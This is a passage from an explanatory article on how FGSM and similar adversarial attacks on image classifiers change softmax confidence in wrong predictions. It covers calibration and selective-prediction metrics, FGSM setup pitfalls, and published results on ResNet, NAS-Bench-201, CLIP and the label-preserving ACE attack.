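*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reports the same pattern, with at least 5% of answers changing even where accuracy moved by no more than 2%. It points out that a wrong answer that changes has only a one-in-three chance of becoming correct, which makes it hard to explain why changes from wrong to right nearly cancel changes from right to wrong.

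Gains and losses are less likely to cancel under a true-label FGSM step, which is designed to lower the true class's probability on every image and so should produce few gains. On a small test set, a few gains could still offset a few losses. Unless each image's label is also known, the ResNet-50 result mentioned earlier, in which accuracy stayed at 53.33%, is compatible with every row of the table.

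### When the set of errors changes

Many evaluations average the confidence of whatever images are wrong after the attack. Suppose a network misclassifies four images with a mean confidence of 0.50, and the attack raises that mean to 0.60. The attack also makes the network misclassify three images it had classified correctly, each with a confidence of 0.35. The mean over all seven errors is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.60 + 3 \times 0.35}{7} \approx 0.49$$

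The average confidence of errors fell from 0.50 to 0.49, even though the original errors gained 0.10 on average. The average can also rise when confidence in the original errors falls. If confidence in the four original errors had fallen to 0.40 and the three new errors had a confidence of 0.90, the overall average would have risen to 0.61.

The new errors can raise or lower the average confidence, depending partly on the step size ε. After a short step, a newly misclassified image is usually close to the boundary between two classes, so the network's confidence in its prediction tends to be low. After a long step, that confidence can be very high, as it was for the maxout network that Goodfellow and colleagues attacked.

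The mean confidence of the errors can also rise because an attack corrects some of them. Suppose four wrong predictions have confidences of 0.30, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70, and an attack corrects the first two without affecting the others. The mean rises from 0.50 to 0.65, even though the confidence of each remaining error is unchanged. Using a fixed list of images avoids this problem because corrected images stay on the list.

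### What the standard metrics measure

Four metrics are common in studies of confidence, and each of them combines errors with correct answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts n predictions into M bins by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

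Here |B_m| is the number of predictions in bin m. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average cross-entropy loss, and the Brier score is the average squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_{i,y_i}, \qquad \text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k}\,(p_{i,k} - o_{i,k})^2$$

In these formulas, p_{i,k} is the probability of class k for image i, y_i is the image's true class, and o_{i,k} is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class.

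AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, concerns selective prediction, in which a user accepts only the most confident answers. Coverage is the share of answers the user accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. With the predictions sorted from most to least confident, and E_j errors among the first j,

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{E_j}{j}$$

The table gives ten invented predictions from a ten-class network, seven right and three wrong. It compares two attacks, neither of which changes a predicted label. Attack A only raises confidence in the wrong answers, and Attack B only lowers confidence in the right ones.

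| Prediction | Before | After Attack A | After Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, right | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 2, right | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| 3, right | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 4, right | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 5, right | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| 6, right | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| 7, right | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 8, wrong | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| 9, wrong | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| 10, wrong | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.44 |

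The clean predictions fall into three of five equal-width bins. The bin from 0.8 to 1.0 holds four predictions, all of them right, with an average confidence of 0.91, so the gap between accuracy and confidence is 0.09. The bin from 0.6 to 0.8 has two right out of three and an average confidence of 0.693, a gap of 0.027. The bin from 0.4 to 0.6 has one right out of three and an average confidence of 0.507, a gap of 0.173. Weighting these gaps by each bin's share of the predictions (0.4, 0.3 and 0.3) gives an ECE of 0.096.

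AURC is the average selective risk over all ten acceptance levels. The clean errors rank seventh, ninth and tenth by confidence, so the selective risk is zero for the first six levels, then 1/7, 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10, which gives an AURC of 0.079. After either attack, the errors rank third, sixth and eighth, and the AURC is 0.241.

| Metric | Before | After Attack A | After Attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
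| ECE, five bins | 0.096 | 0.198 | 0.198 |
| AURC | 0.079 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Mean confidence minus accuracy | +0.024 | +0.110 | −0.172 |
| Mean confidence, originally wrong | 0.533 | 0.820 | 0.533 |
| Mean confidence, originally right | 0.806 | 0.806 | 0.526 |

ECE and AURC are the same after both attacks, although only Attack A made the network more confident in its wrong predictions. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes that ECE doesn't show whether a network is overconfident or underconfident. The difference between mean confidence and accuracy separates the two attacks here, but it wouldn't if an attack raised confidence in wrong predictions and lowered it in correct ones by enough to offset the increase. Only the mean change in confidence over the images the network originally misclassified isolates the effect on wrong predictions.

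ECE is also sensitive to the choice of bins, as Pavlovic (2025) explains in *Understanding Model Calibration*. With ten bins instead of five, the clean ECE in the example would be 0.144, and the two attacks would no longer tie, with an ECE of 0.262 for A and 0.300 for B. ECE also depends on accuracy, so it can change when confidence does not. If an attack cut accuracy from 80% to 30% but left every confidence at 0.8, ECE would rise from 0 to 0.5.

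Si, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Re-Examining Calibration*, object to ECE because overconfident errors and underconfident correct answers in the same bin cancel out. In their tests on question answering, temperature scaling cut one model's ECE from 27.1 to 4.0 (on a scale of 0 to 100) but barely helped the model separate right answers from wrong ones. They propose measuring the average confidence on wrong predictions (ICE_neg) and the average of 1 minus the confidence on correct predictions (ICE_pos). Their main metric, MacroCE, is the mean of the two.

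ICE_neg is the right measure of confidence in errors, provided the evaluator computes it on the fixed list and not on the predictions that are wrong after the attack. MacroCE again mixes the two effects. In the example, it rises from 0.364 to 0.507 after Attack A and to 0.504 after Attack B.

AURC depends only on the order of the confidences. An attack that raised all ten confidences without changing their order would leave AURC at 0.079, however large the increases. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) also criticises AURC for giving too much weight to errors with high confidence. With ten predictions, an error with the highest confidence adds about 29 times as much to AURC as an error with the lowest. The paper's alternative, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by the total number of predictions instead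 of the number accepted, which reduces that ratio to 10. In the example, AUGRC roughly doubles, from 0.07 to 0.16, while AURC triples. Neither measure can distinguish Attack A from Attack B.

When the network is wrong, NLL depends only on the probability of the true class, so it doesn't measure the network's confidence in its mistake. In the two-pixel example, NLL rises from about 2.3 to 2.9 while the probability of the original wrong class falls. A true-label step is designed to raise NLL, so a higher NLL shows little more than that the attack worked as intended. The Brier score responds more directly to the wrong class's probability because it includes the square of that probability, but it also depends on every other class.

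Both scores are averages over images, so an evaluator can compute them for only the images the classifier got wrong before the attack. Published figures usually cover the whole test set. Galil and El-Yaniv, for example, report AURC, NLL and Brier scores for an attack that raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones. Scores for the whole set don't show how much each of these two changes contributes to the worse results.

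### Why the margin belongs next to the confidence

When confidence is close to 1, it can fail to show most of an attack's effect. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading* (Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem, 2018) uses three altered versions of one photograph of an arctic fox. ResNet-50 classifies all three as a radio with a confidence of 1, but the radio logit is about 100 for one, 500 for another and 4,000 for the third. Among unaltered ImageNet validation images, the highest logit this network produces is about 52 for any class and about 23 for the radio class.

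Their follow-up, *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve, 2019), tracked 1,000 adversarial examples on ResNet-50 over 100 steps of two attacks, an iterated version of FGSM and the slower Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small perturbation. Average confidence reached almost 100% within a few steps, while the top logit kept rising.

These attacks take many steps, and the 2018 experiments had no limit on the total perturbation, so a single small FGSM step won't produce logits in the thousands. Flattening still affects errors that start out confident. In the earlier two-class example, the same rise in the margin added 0.37 to a confidence of 0.60 but only about 0.03 to one of 0.97. The average gain therefore depends heavily on how many errors were already confident, and two networks can show very different average gains under equally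 strong attacks.

The top logit by itself is not a good substitute. Ozbulak and colleagues also optimised images for two classes at once, which raised both logits far above the rest. ResNet-50's confidence in the leading class fell even as that class's logit grew, because the runner-up's logit grew faster. The margin between the two shrinks in such a case, in line with the confidence. For many classes, the margin that corresponds exactly to confidence is

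$$\log\frac{p_c}{1 - p_c} = z_c - \log\sum_{k \neq c} e^{z_k}$$

The right-hand side uses only logits, so it can still measure changes after p_c has rounded to 1. Confidence should still be reported alongside it, because a change in margin from 7 to 10 doesn't matter to someone who accepts any answer with confidence above 0.8.

### Settings to report

Two evaluators who follow the same procedure can get different results if they set up FGSM differently. They need to state which label they used in the loss, the sign of the step, the scale of ε, whether they applied the perturbation before or after normalisation, how they clipped the result, and any other preprocessing. The choice of label or sign can reverse the direction of the change in confidence, for the reasons given in the previous section.

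Normalisation is easy to get wrong. Most networks expect pixel values with a mean subtracted and the result divided by a standard deviation. In the PyTorch tutorial, Inkawhich undoes this step before the attack, changes the pixels by up to ε on the 0 to 1 scale, clips them to that range and normalises again. The standard deviation for MNIST is 0.3081, so applying ε = 0.25 directly to the normalised image would change pixels by only 0.077 on the 0 to 1 scale. Accuracy would then probably fall only to between 96.3% and 90.59%, the tutorial's results for ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, instead of to 32.54%, its result for ε = 0.25. An evaluator could wrongly conclude that the network is robust.

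Clipping has to use the same scale as the pixels. In the tutorial's normalised units, black is −0.42 and white is 2.82, so clipping a normalised image to between 0 and 1 would alter it severely even with no attack. At ε = 0, the full code should give every image the same label and confidence as the clean run, so comparing the two runs catches this mistake.

Saving an altered image in an ordinary 8-bit format rounds away very small changes. Galil and El-Yaniv test values of ε as low as 0.00005 on the 0 to 1 scale, and even their ε of 0.0005 is only about an eighth of one grey level, so rounding would remove it. Ozbulak and colleagues, by contrast, required their altered images to be valid 8-bit images. An evaluator should also state whether ε is the same for every image, because some attacks shrink it until the label stays unchanged.

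### Why data on existing errors are scarce

Researchers often test attacks only on images the network classifies correctly. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, sampled 1,000 images from each of three datasets to test FGSM. Their misclassification rates cover only the 987 MNIST images, 962 CIFAR-10 images and 792 ImageNet images that the networks classified correctly before the attack. Their black-box attack runs only while the network still predicts the true class, so it would return an already misclassified image unchanged. For their transfer experiments, Ozbulak and colleagues kept only images that all three of their networks classified correctly.

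Excluding images the classifier already gets wrong makes sense when measuring how often an attack causes an error, since counting existing errors would inflate the success rate. But it removes the images needed to study confidence in existing errors, and readers can't recover that data from the published results.

To compute accuracy, the code in Inkawhich's PyTorch tutorial divides the number of correct predictions by all 10,000 digits, including the 127 it skips. It therefore counts those 127 as wrong at every ε without attacking them. An FGSM step that uses the true label can occasionally correct a wrong prediction, but the reported accuracy would not include that gain.

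Galil and El-Yaniv, by contrast, attack all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, including those the network already misclassifies. For one network, EfficientNet-B0, they plot separate histograms of confidence for right and wrong answers before and after the attack. The histograms don't pair each image's two confidence scores, but the attack doesn't change any predicted label, so the set of errors stays the same.

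Collecting paired data with the tutorial's code would only require deleting the check that skips wrong images and saving the network's outputs before and after the attack. Those outputs are log-probabilities, so subtracting one class's output from another's gives a logit margin. If the changes in confidence had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over the 127 digits would be accurate to about ±0.035.

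## What studies of ordinary FGSM report

In January 2025, Umesh Yadav and colleagues reported in *Exploring Secure Machine Learning Through Payload Injection and FGSM Attacks on ResNet-50* that their attack raised the network's confidence but left its accuracy at 53.33%. The network already misclassified some of the images before the attack. In larger tests of FGSM on ordinary ImageNet networks, accuracy collapses, often to below 20%. Either the ResNet-50 result shows something those tests miss, or the attack wasn't ordinary FGSM.

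### Fifteen images and a ResNet-50

Yadav and colleagues used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and 15 images whose true classes they checked by hand. The network classified eight images correctly before the attack and eight afterwards, an accuracy of 53.33% each time. Its confidence rose on all 15. They also hid extra data, a "payload", in a copy of each image and attacked the copies. Accuracy was again 53.33%, and confidence rose on 14 of the 15.

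The paper's abstract accurately reports that confidence in incorrect predictions rose, but it omits that confidence in correct predictions rose too. Only seven images provide evidence about the network's mistakes.

Accuracy measured on 15 images is very imprecise. The exact 95% interval for eight correct out of 15 runs from about 27% to 79%. Comparing the same images before and after the attack is only slightly more informative. If none of the eight correct answers changed, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of correct answers that the attack would overturn in a larger sample is 0 to 32%.

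Chance is a poor explanation for the rise in confidence. If each image's confidence were equally likely to go up or down, all 15 would go up about once in 33,000 attempts, so something in the procedure was raising it. Yadav and colleagues report how many images gained confidence but not the average gain, so a rise of 0.01 counts the same as a rise of 0.40. They list changes in predicted class among their metrics but give no total for them. They also don't state ε, so nobody can repeat the attack exactly.

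### Why the printed formula doesn't explain the result

Yadav and colleagues give the usual untargeted formula, which adds ε times the sign of the loss gradient, but they call the attack targeted. They attribute the higher confidence to an attack crafted to "maximize the model's loss with respect to a chosen class". But raising the loss on a class lowers that class's probability. A targeted step towards a wrong class could raise confidence in that class, but it would also tend to make correct predictions wrong, and accuracy didn't fall.

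The eight correct images are the main problem. If the network still classifies an image correctly after the attack, higher softmax confidence means a higher probability for the true class and so a lower loss, whatever the step size. Unless some predicted labels changed and the increases and decreases happened to cancel, the attack lowered the loss that the formula is supposed to raise.

A step that raises confidence is the most natural explanation for this pattern, and it is an easy mistake to make in code. A programmer could use the predicted class as the label and subtract the gradient's sign instead of adding it. They could also compute the gradient of the predicted class's score instead of the loss, then add the gradient's sign. Either version is a targeted step towards the class the network already predicts, which might be why the paper uses the word "targeted".

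Another possibility is that ε was so large that the step went beyond the region where the gradient predicts how the logits change. If the logits were linear, a predicted fall in confidence would hold at every ε, so they would have to curve enough to reverse the effect on all eight correctly classified images. Or the attack may have changed labels in both directions, with exactly as many corrections as new errors and higher confidence in each new label. Both explanations seem unlikely, though an exact tie is conceivable with 15 images.

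A preprocessing fault could also raise confidence, independently of the gradient. If the code normalised the attacked images properly but not the clean ones, the network would tend to be less confident on the clean images, and the attack would appear to raise its confidence. The low clean accuracy is weak evidence for such a fault. The ResNet-50 that Galil and El-Yaniv tested is right on 76.01% of ImageNet's validation images, and a network with that accuracy would get eight or fewer of 15 such images right only about 5% of the time. But Yadav and colleagues may have chosen harder images.

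The paper doesn't show which of these happened. Running the attack at ε = 0 would reveal a preprocessing fault, and comparing the true-label loss before and after the attack would reveal a reversed sign.

### The usual result is a large loss of accuracy

The closest comparison for the ResNet-50 comes from *Analysing Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning* (Jung, Akhtar and Hassan, 2021), which tested 16 attacks on four pretrained ImageNet networks, using 1,000 validation images that all four classified correctly. One attack was a single gradient-sign step with ε = 8, evidently out of 255. It fooled ResNet-50 on 92.4% of the images, VGG-16 on 97.7%, MobileNet on 98.3% and Inception v3 on 66.3%.

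If each of the eight images that Yadav and colleagues' network classified correctly had a 92.4% chance of changing label, the probability that none would change is roughly one in a billion. An ε much smaller than 8 could explain unchanged labels, but not the rise in confidence on all eight images, because even a very small true-label step should slightly lower confidence in the correct answer.

Sen and Dasgupta (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Classification Models*, tested three pretrained networks at ten values of ε. Sen, Sen and Chatterjee (2023) repeated the design on three more networks in a paper with the same main title. The table gives the networks' top-1 error rates in percent.

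| Network | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.02 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 19.10 | 83.44 | 93.56 | 96.76 | 96.92 |
| GoogLeNet | 25.26 | 82.76 | 91.10 | 95.14 | 95.40 |
| DenseNet-161 | 15.10 | 79.08 | 90.08 | 94.38 | 94.10 |
| ResNet-101 | 13.30 | 77.18 | 87.10 | 92.02 | 91.06 |
| AlexNet | 28.06 | 79.04 | 92.28 | 98.80 | 99.48 |
| RegNetY 400MF | 18.72 | 89.56 | 95.12 | 97.00 | 96.24 |

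Most of the increase in error occurs at the smallest ε. Above about ε = 0.05 the error rate barely changes, and for ResNet-101 it falls slightly, from a peak of 92.20% at ε = 0.06 to 91.06% at ε = 0.10.

Both papers leave the scale of ε unclear. They describe ε = 0.02 as a change of about 1 on the 0 to 255 scale, but if pixels run from 0 to 1, the change is 5.1. The description would be right if the step was applied after normalisation. Code for ImageNet networks usually divides pixel values by a standard deviation of about 0.225, and 0.02 × 0.225 × 255 is about 1.1. The smallest step in the table is therefore either 2.6 or about 0.6 grey levels. Either way, a change that people would struggle to see makes these networks misclassify more than three-quarters of the images.

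Sen and Dasgupta describe their test set as the whole ImageNet dataset, but it was probably smaller, because every error rate is a multiple of 0.02 percentage points, as it would be with 5,000 images. It may also have been easier than the standard test set. Their clean error rate for DenseNet-161 is 15.10%, while the ImageNet benchmark accuracy they quote for the same network, 77.8%, implies an error rate of 22.2%. This makes the clean figures doubtful as baselines, but it can't explain error rates of around 90% under attack.

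Error rates from 2016 are lower, mainly because they come from Inception networks. Besides the rates of 63% to 69% mentioned earlier, Kurakin and colleagues report that an undefended Inception v3, after 90,000 training steps, had an error rate of 23.2% on clean images, 59.3% at ε = 2 out of 255 and 63.3% at ε = 16. In a separate test on 1,000 images at ε = 16, the rates were 62% for Inception v4, 65% and 66% for two copies of Inception v3, and 70% for a version of Inception v3 with a different activation function.

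These rates aren't directly comparable with the 66.3% that Jung, Akhtar and Hassan found for Inception v3, because Kurakin and colleagues count every wrong answer, including those the network gave before the attack. Inception v3 gets about 22% of clean images wrong. If all of these stayed wrong, an error rate of 65% would mean that the attack fooled the network on about 55% of the rest.

Kurakin and colleagues also tested each network on images attacked using a different network's gradient. At ε = 16, the error rate was still 45% to 55%, so an attack can greatly reduce a network's accuracy without using that network's own gradient.

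Increasing the step size ε doesn't necessarily reduce accuracy further. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* reports that Inception v3's accuracy under a single step stays about the same from ε = 2 to ε = 32, then falls slowly to almost zero at ε = 128, where the noise also makes the images unrecognisable to people. On an undefended network, the plateau is far below the clean accuracy.

### Networks for which accuracy holds up

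A network can keep most of its ImageNet accuracy under a single-step attack if it was trained on images altered by such attacks. Kurakin and colleagues trained one Inception v3 on images altered by a step towards the least likely class. Its accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% against the same kind of step at ε = 8. Yadav and colleagues don't mention any such training, so this doesn't explain their result.

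Another Inception v3, trained on ordinary FGSM images, rose in accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 88.7% under attack at ε = 8, because of the label leaking described earlier. Kurakin and colleagues don't point this out, but the attack must therefore have corrected at least 12.1% of all the images, which is just over half of the 23.4% that the network originally misclassified.

On that network, then, a true-label step often corrected a wrong answer rather than making the network more confident in it. This is a special case, because the network had learned to recognise the attack.

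### Most errors after an attack are new

Accuracy falls so much under attack that the usual figures reveal little about existing mistakes. For ResNet-34 in the table, the error rate rises by 74.46 percentage points, from 19.10% to 93.56%, at ε = 0.02, so at least 80% of the errors after the attack are new. The same calculation gives 70% for AlexNet and 85% for ResNet-101, with the other three networks in between. These shares are minimums because the attack may also have corrected some of the original errors. An average confidence over all the wrong answers would therefore mostly describe images that the network classified correctly before the attack.

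Sen and Dasgupta don't report such an average, but they list the top five classes and their probabilities for four example images. All three networks classified all four images correctly before the attack. The table gives softmax confidence before and after a step of ε = 0.02, with the class each network predicted afterwards.

| True class | ResNet-34 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
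| Tench | 0.98 → 0.67 (coho) | 0.98 → 0.27 (coho) | 1.00 → 0.68 (coho) |
| Goldfish | 1.00 → 0.59 (barracouta) | 0.96 → 0.06 (goldfish) | 1.00 → 0.71 (barracouta) |
| Great white shark | 0.99 → 0.27 (dugong) | 0.82 → 0.19 (weasel) | 0.95 → 0.48 (sea lion) |
| Tiger shark | 0.91 → 0.25 (otter) | 0.35 → 0.55 (platypus) | 0.99 → 0.90 (great white shark) |

Average confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.47, and confidence rose in only one of the 12 cases. GoogLeNet still classified the goldfish correctly after the attack. It gave "goldfish" a probability of only 0.0553, but the rest was spread so thinly that no other class had a higher probability. This result, which Sen and Dasgupta report themselves, contradicts their statement that none of the networks could classify any of the four images correctly after the attack.

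Sen, Sen and Chatterjee report the same information for ResNet-101 on four images. Confidence fell on three of them. On the fourth, a tiger shark, the prediction changed from the correct label at 0.58 confidence to "electric ray" at 0.88. Across both papers, confidence rose in two of 16 cases, the two that started with the lowest confidence and so had the most room to rise.

The examples are a narrow sample. Both papers describe the images as randomly chosen, but all eight show fish and have index numbers below 30, so they seem to come from the start of a list sorted by class. They are still a useful contrast to the 2014 MNIST result, where a maxout network's new errors had an average confidence of 97.6%. On photographs with a much smaller ε, the confidence of new errors can be quite low.

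### How far one step moves the logits

The published probabilities also give a rough estimate of the effect's size in real ImageNet networks. Before the attack, ResNet-34 gave the tench image a probability of 0.9817 for tench and 0.0085 for coho, so the tench logit was higher by ln(0.9817/0.0085), or about 4.7. After the attack, the probabilities were 0.0128 for tench and 0.6684 for coho, so the coho logit was higher by about 4.0. One step therefore moved the margin by about 8.7.

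Four of the 16 cases include values for both classes, before and after the attack, with enough digits for this calculation. The table gives the true class's lead over the class that replaced it.

| Network and true class | New class | Lead before | Lead after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, tench | coho | 4.7 | −4.0 | 8.7 |
| GoogLeNet, tench | coho | 4.9 | −0.2 | 5.1 |
| DenseNet-161, tiger shark | great white shark | 5.4 | −5.0 | 10.4 |
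| ResNet-101, hammerhead | tiger shark | 1.5 | −3.4 | 4.9 |

The invented two-class example in the section on first-order effects assumed a shift of 2.95, which raised confidence in a wrong answer from 0.60 to 0.97. These real shifts are all larger, so the example didn't exaggerate the size of the shift. But the comparison makes the attack look stronger because each real shift is for the class that ended up with the highest logit. Other classes will usually have gained less on the true class. The images were also all classified correctly before the attack, so the shifts don't measure what happens to an existing mistake.

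Jung, Akhtar and Hassan checked the new prediction for all 64,000 of their adversarial images. In 52.2% of cases, it was the class that had ranked second on the clean image. The classes that had ranked third, fourth and fifth became the prediction in 12.2%, 5.8% and 3.4% of cases, and a lower-ranked class did in 21.6%. The attack failed in the remaining 4.7%. One photograph of jeans became "miniskirt" in 63 of its 64 attacked versions, although in the example they show, "miniskirt" had a probability of only 1.02% before the attack.

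This suggests that when an attack takes probability away from the true class, much of it often goes to the leading wrong class. On an image the network already misclassifies, that class is the network's current answer, so a true-label step may well raise its confidence in that answer more often than not. This is a guess from indirect evidence, because Jung, Akhtar and Hassan included only images that the networks classified correctly, and only three of their 16 attacks take a single step. They recorded the confidence of every prediction but focused their analysis on labels.

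### Confidence across 6,466 architectures

*Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*, by Steffen Jung, Jovita Lukasik and Margret Keuper, has by far the largest collection of confidence scores under FGSM. It covers every distinct network in NAS-Bench-201, a catalogue of small image classifiers that researchers use to compare methods of automated network design. The networks share an outer structure and differ in a repeating block with six connections. Each connection can be one of five operations, such as a 3 by 3 convolution or a direct copy of the input. This gives 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct.

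The catalogue includes each network trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, which has 120 ImageNet classes at a resolution of 16 by 16 pixels, for a total of 19,398 trained networks. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper attacked each one with true-label FGSM at 11 values of ε. Ten of these range from 0.1/255 to 8/255. The last is 255/255, the full pixel range, which pushes pixel values to black or white and effectively erases the image.

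For each network and each ε, they saved the average confidence of correct predictions and of incorrect ones. In their plot for CIFAR-10, confidence in correct predictions falls as ε increases, while confidence in incorrect predictions rises up to a certain ε and then falls. This is the broadest evidence that confidence in wrong answers can rise under ordinary FGSM. It covers thousands of networks, whereas Yadav and colleagues tested one.

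However, the two averages cover different sets of images, because FGSM causes new errors. In the paper, networks that an automated search selected for high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 94.65% accuracy on clean images and 63.95% under FGSM at ε = 1/255. Their error rate rose from 5.35% to 36.05%, so at least 85% of the errors at that ε were on images the networks had classified correctly before the attack.

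The rise in the plot could therefore come mostly from new errors, which tend to gain confidence as the step gets longer. Confidence in the original errors might rise, stay level or fall, and the average would hardly show it. The later drop is also ambiguous, because it can occur whether or not the logits curve.

The fall in confidence for correct predictions is easier to interpret. The FGSM step lowers the probability of the true class, and images that are still classified correctly usually have a smaller lead over the next class. However, low-confidence images become errors first, which tends to raise the average confidence of the correct predictions that remain. Since the average still fell, the drop in confidence on the remaining images must have outweighed this effect.

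Jung, Lukasik and Keuper released their data, but the averages don't show what happened to a particular image. Someone with the trained networks could find this out with fairly little effort by running the paired measurement described earlier on each network's clean errors. The results would still cover only small images and at most 120 classes.

Accuracy under attack also depends on the network. Among 408 of these architectures with the same number of parameters, average accuracy on CIFAR-10 across all of the paper's attacks ranged from 21% to 40%. Because accuracy varied this much, one network's change in confidence may not apply to the others.

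### Attacks on CLIP

All the networks above are convolutional, meaning they apply small filters across the whole image. Many newer systems work differently. CLIP, for example, is a vision-language model that learns to match images with text. It can classify an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, without training on a fixed set of classes.

*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) reports that CLIP gives "spuriously confident predictions when attacked". It compares the distribution of CLIP's uncertainty on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images at ε = 1/255. The paper also proposes a way to fine-tune CLIP so that its uncertainty under attack better reflects how unreliable its answers are.

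Misplaced confidence is therefore not limited to older convolutional networks. But this experiment used AutoAttack (a set of strong attacks) and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Both search over many steps, so CLIP's confidence under them is a poor guide to its confidence after one FGSM step, which could easily be lower.

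## Attacks that change confidence and keep the label

Ordinary FGSM changes so many predictions that it is hard to tell what happens to the answers that were already wrong. An attack that keeps every predicted label avoids this problem because the set of errors stays the same. Galil and El-Yaniv's *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* presents the attack of this kind closest to FGSM, called Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). Like FGSM, ACE computes one gradient per image, but it chooses the sign and length of the step separately for each image.

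### How ACE works

The attacker needs to know each image's true label and the network's prediction. ACE then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the network's confidence in its predicted class with respect to the image, and keep only the signs.
2. If the prediction is wrong, add ε times the signs to the image. If it is right, subtract them.
3. Run the network on the altered image. If the predicted class is the same as before, use this image.
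4. If the class has changed, halve ε and try again from the original image. After 15 failed attempts, return the image unaltered.

A probability and its logarithm rise together, so their gradients have the same signs. ACE is therefore the confidence-raising step described earlier when the classifier's answer is wrong, and ordinary FGSM with a step short enough to keep the label when the answer is right. The attacker uses the true label only to decide whether to add or subtract the step, not to compute the gradient.

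Halving ε affects right and wrong answers differently. On a right answer, the step moves the image towards the boundary with another class. Suppose the logits are linear and the full step would cross that boundary. The first shorter step that keeps the label covers at least half the distance to the boundary, so the margin over the other class falls by at least half. On a wrong answer, the step usually moves the image away from the boundary, so ACE can usually take the full step. It still has to halve ε if a third class's logit rises faster than the predicted class's.

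Galil and El-Yaniv give an example with two images that EfficientNet-B0 classifies as tanks. The network has high confidence in its label for the first, which does show a tank, and low confidence for the second, which shows binoculars. After the attack, it still classifies both as tanks but is more confident about the binoculars than about the actual tank.

In the white-box version, the gradient comes from the network under attack. In the black-box version, the attacker can query that network only for its predicted label and takes the gradient from an ensemble of ten other networks, all ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet.

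### ImageNet results with accuracy fixed

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on five pretrained networks, using the full ImageNet validation set. Their main measure is AURC, the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all acceptance levels. The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000. It gives ε on a 0 to 1 pixel scale, where 0.005 is about 1.3 grey levels and 0.05 is about 13.

| Network | Accuracy, before and after | Clean AURC | Black-box, ε = 0.005 | Black-box, ε = 0.05 | White-box, ε = 0.005 | Worst possible |
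|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.01% | 69.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 | 555.4 | 582 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.67% | 69.1 | 185.1 | 300.9 | 553.3 | 558 |
| MobileNet V2 | 71.85% | 89.7 | 236.9 | 317.8 | 624.8 | 638 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.15% | 66.8 | 209.8 | 359.7 | 521.6 | 566 |
| VGG-16 | 73.48% | 80.5 | 207.8 | 298.2 | 572.3 | 617 |

The last column follows from the accuracy alone. In the worst case, the network is more confident in every error than in any correct answer. If a share e of all answers is wrong, the error rate among accepted answers is then 100% until the user accepts more than that share. Beyond that point, it is e divided by the share accepted. The average over all acceptance levels is

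$$\text{AURC}_{\max} = e + e \ln\frac{1}{e}$$

The white-box attack reaches between 92% and 99% of this limit on all five networks, although it uses only one gradient per image.

If confidence had no relation to correctness, AURC would be about equal to the error rate, which is 240 for ResNet-50 on the table's scale. The black-box result of 436.9 is worse than a random ranking. The other four networks still rank better than random at ε = 0.005, but worse than random at ε = 0.05. ResNet-50 is probably more vulnerable because the attacker's ensemble contains only ResNet-50s. The results for the other networks better indicate what an attacker can do without knowing the architecture.

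An attacker with access to the network itself can succeed with even smaller changes. At ε = 0.0005, white-box ACE makes the ranking worse than random for all five networks, but a change that small works only if the attacker can give the network the altered pixel values directly.

According to a plot caption in the paper, almost all of the 20% of EfficientNet-B0's answers with the highest confidence are wrong under the white-box attack at ε = 0.005. The paper's introduction instead states that about 20% of the most confident predictions are wrong. The AURC of 553.3 supports the caption, because it is within 1% of the worst possible value. The network can come this close only if nearly all its errors have higher confidence than nearly all its correct answers. It also misclassifies 22.33% of the images, which is enough to fill the top 20%.

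A larger ε doesn't always do more damage. When the black-box attack targets VGG-16 and the user accepts more than 60% of answers, the error rate among accepted answers is higher at ε = 0.005 than at ε = 0.05. Galil and El-Yaniv suggest that overly large steps may move images off a useful path. The earlier analysis gives a related reason. Confidence can rise and then fall as an image moves in a fixed direction, even when the logits are linear.

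ACE can also damage confidence scores other than softmax confidence. SelectiveNet, for example, has a separate output used to accept or reject each answer. Galil and El-Yaniv tested a VGG-16 version trained on CIFAR-10. On clean images, 0.67% of accepted answers were wrong. An attack on the acceptance output at ε = 0.005 raised this to 7.72%, and an attack on the softmax confidence raised it to 8.29%.

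### What the scores show about existing errors

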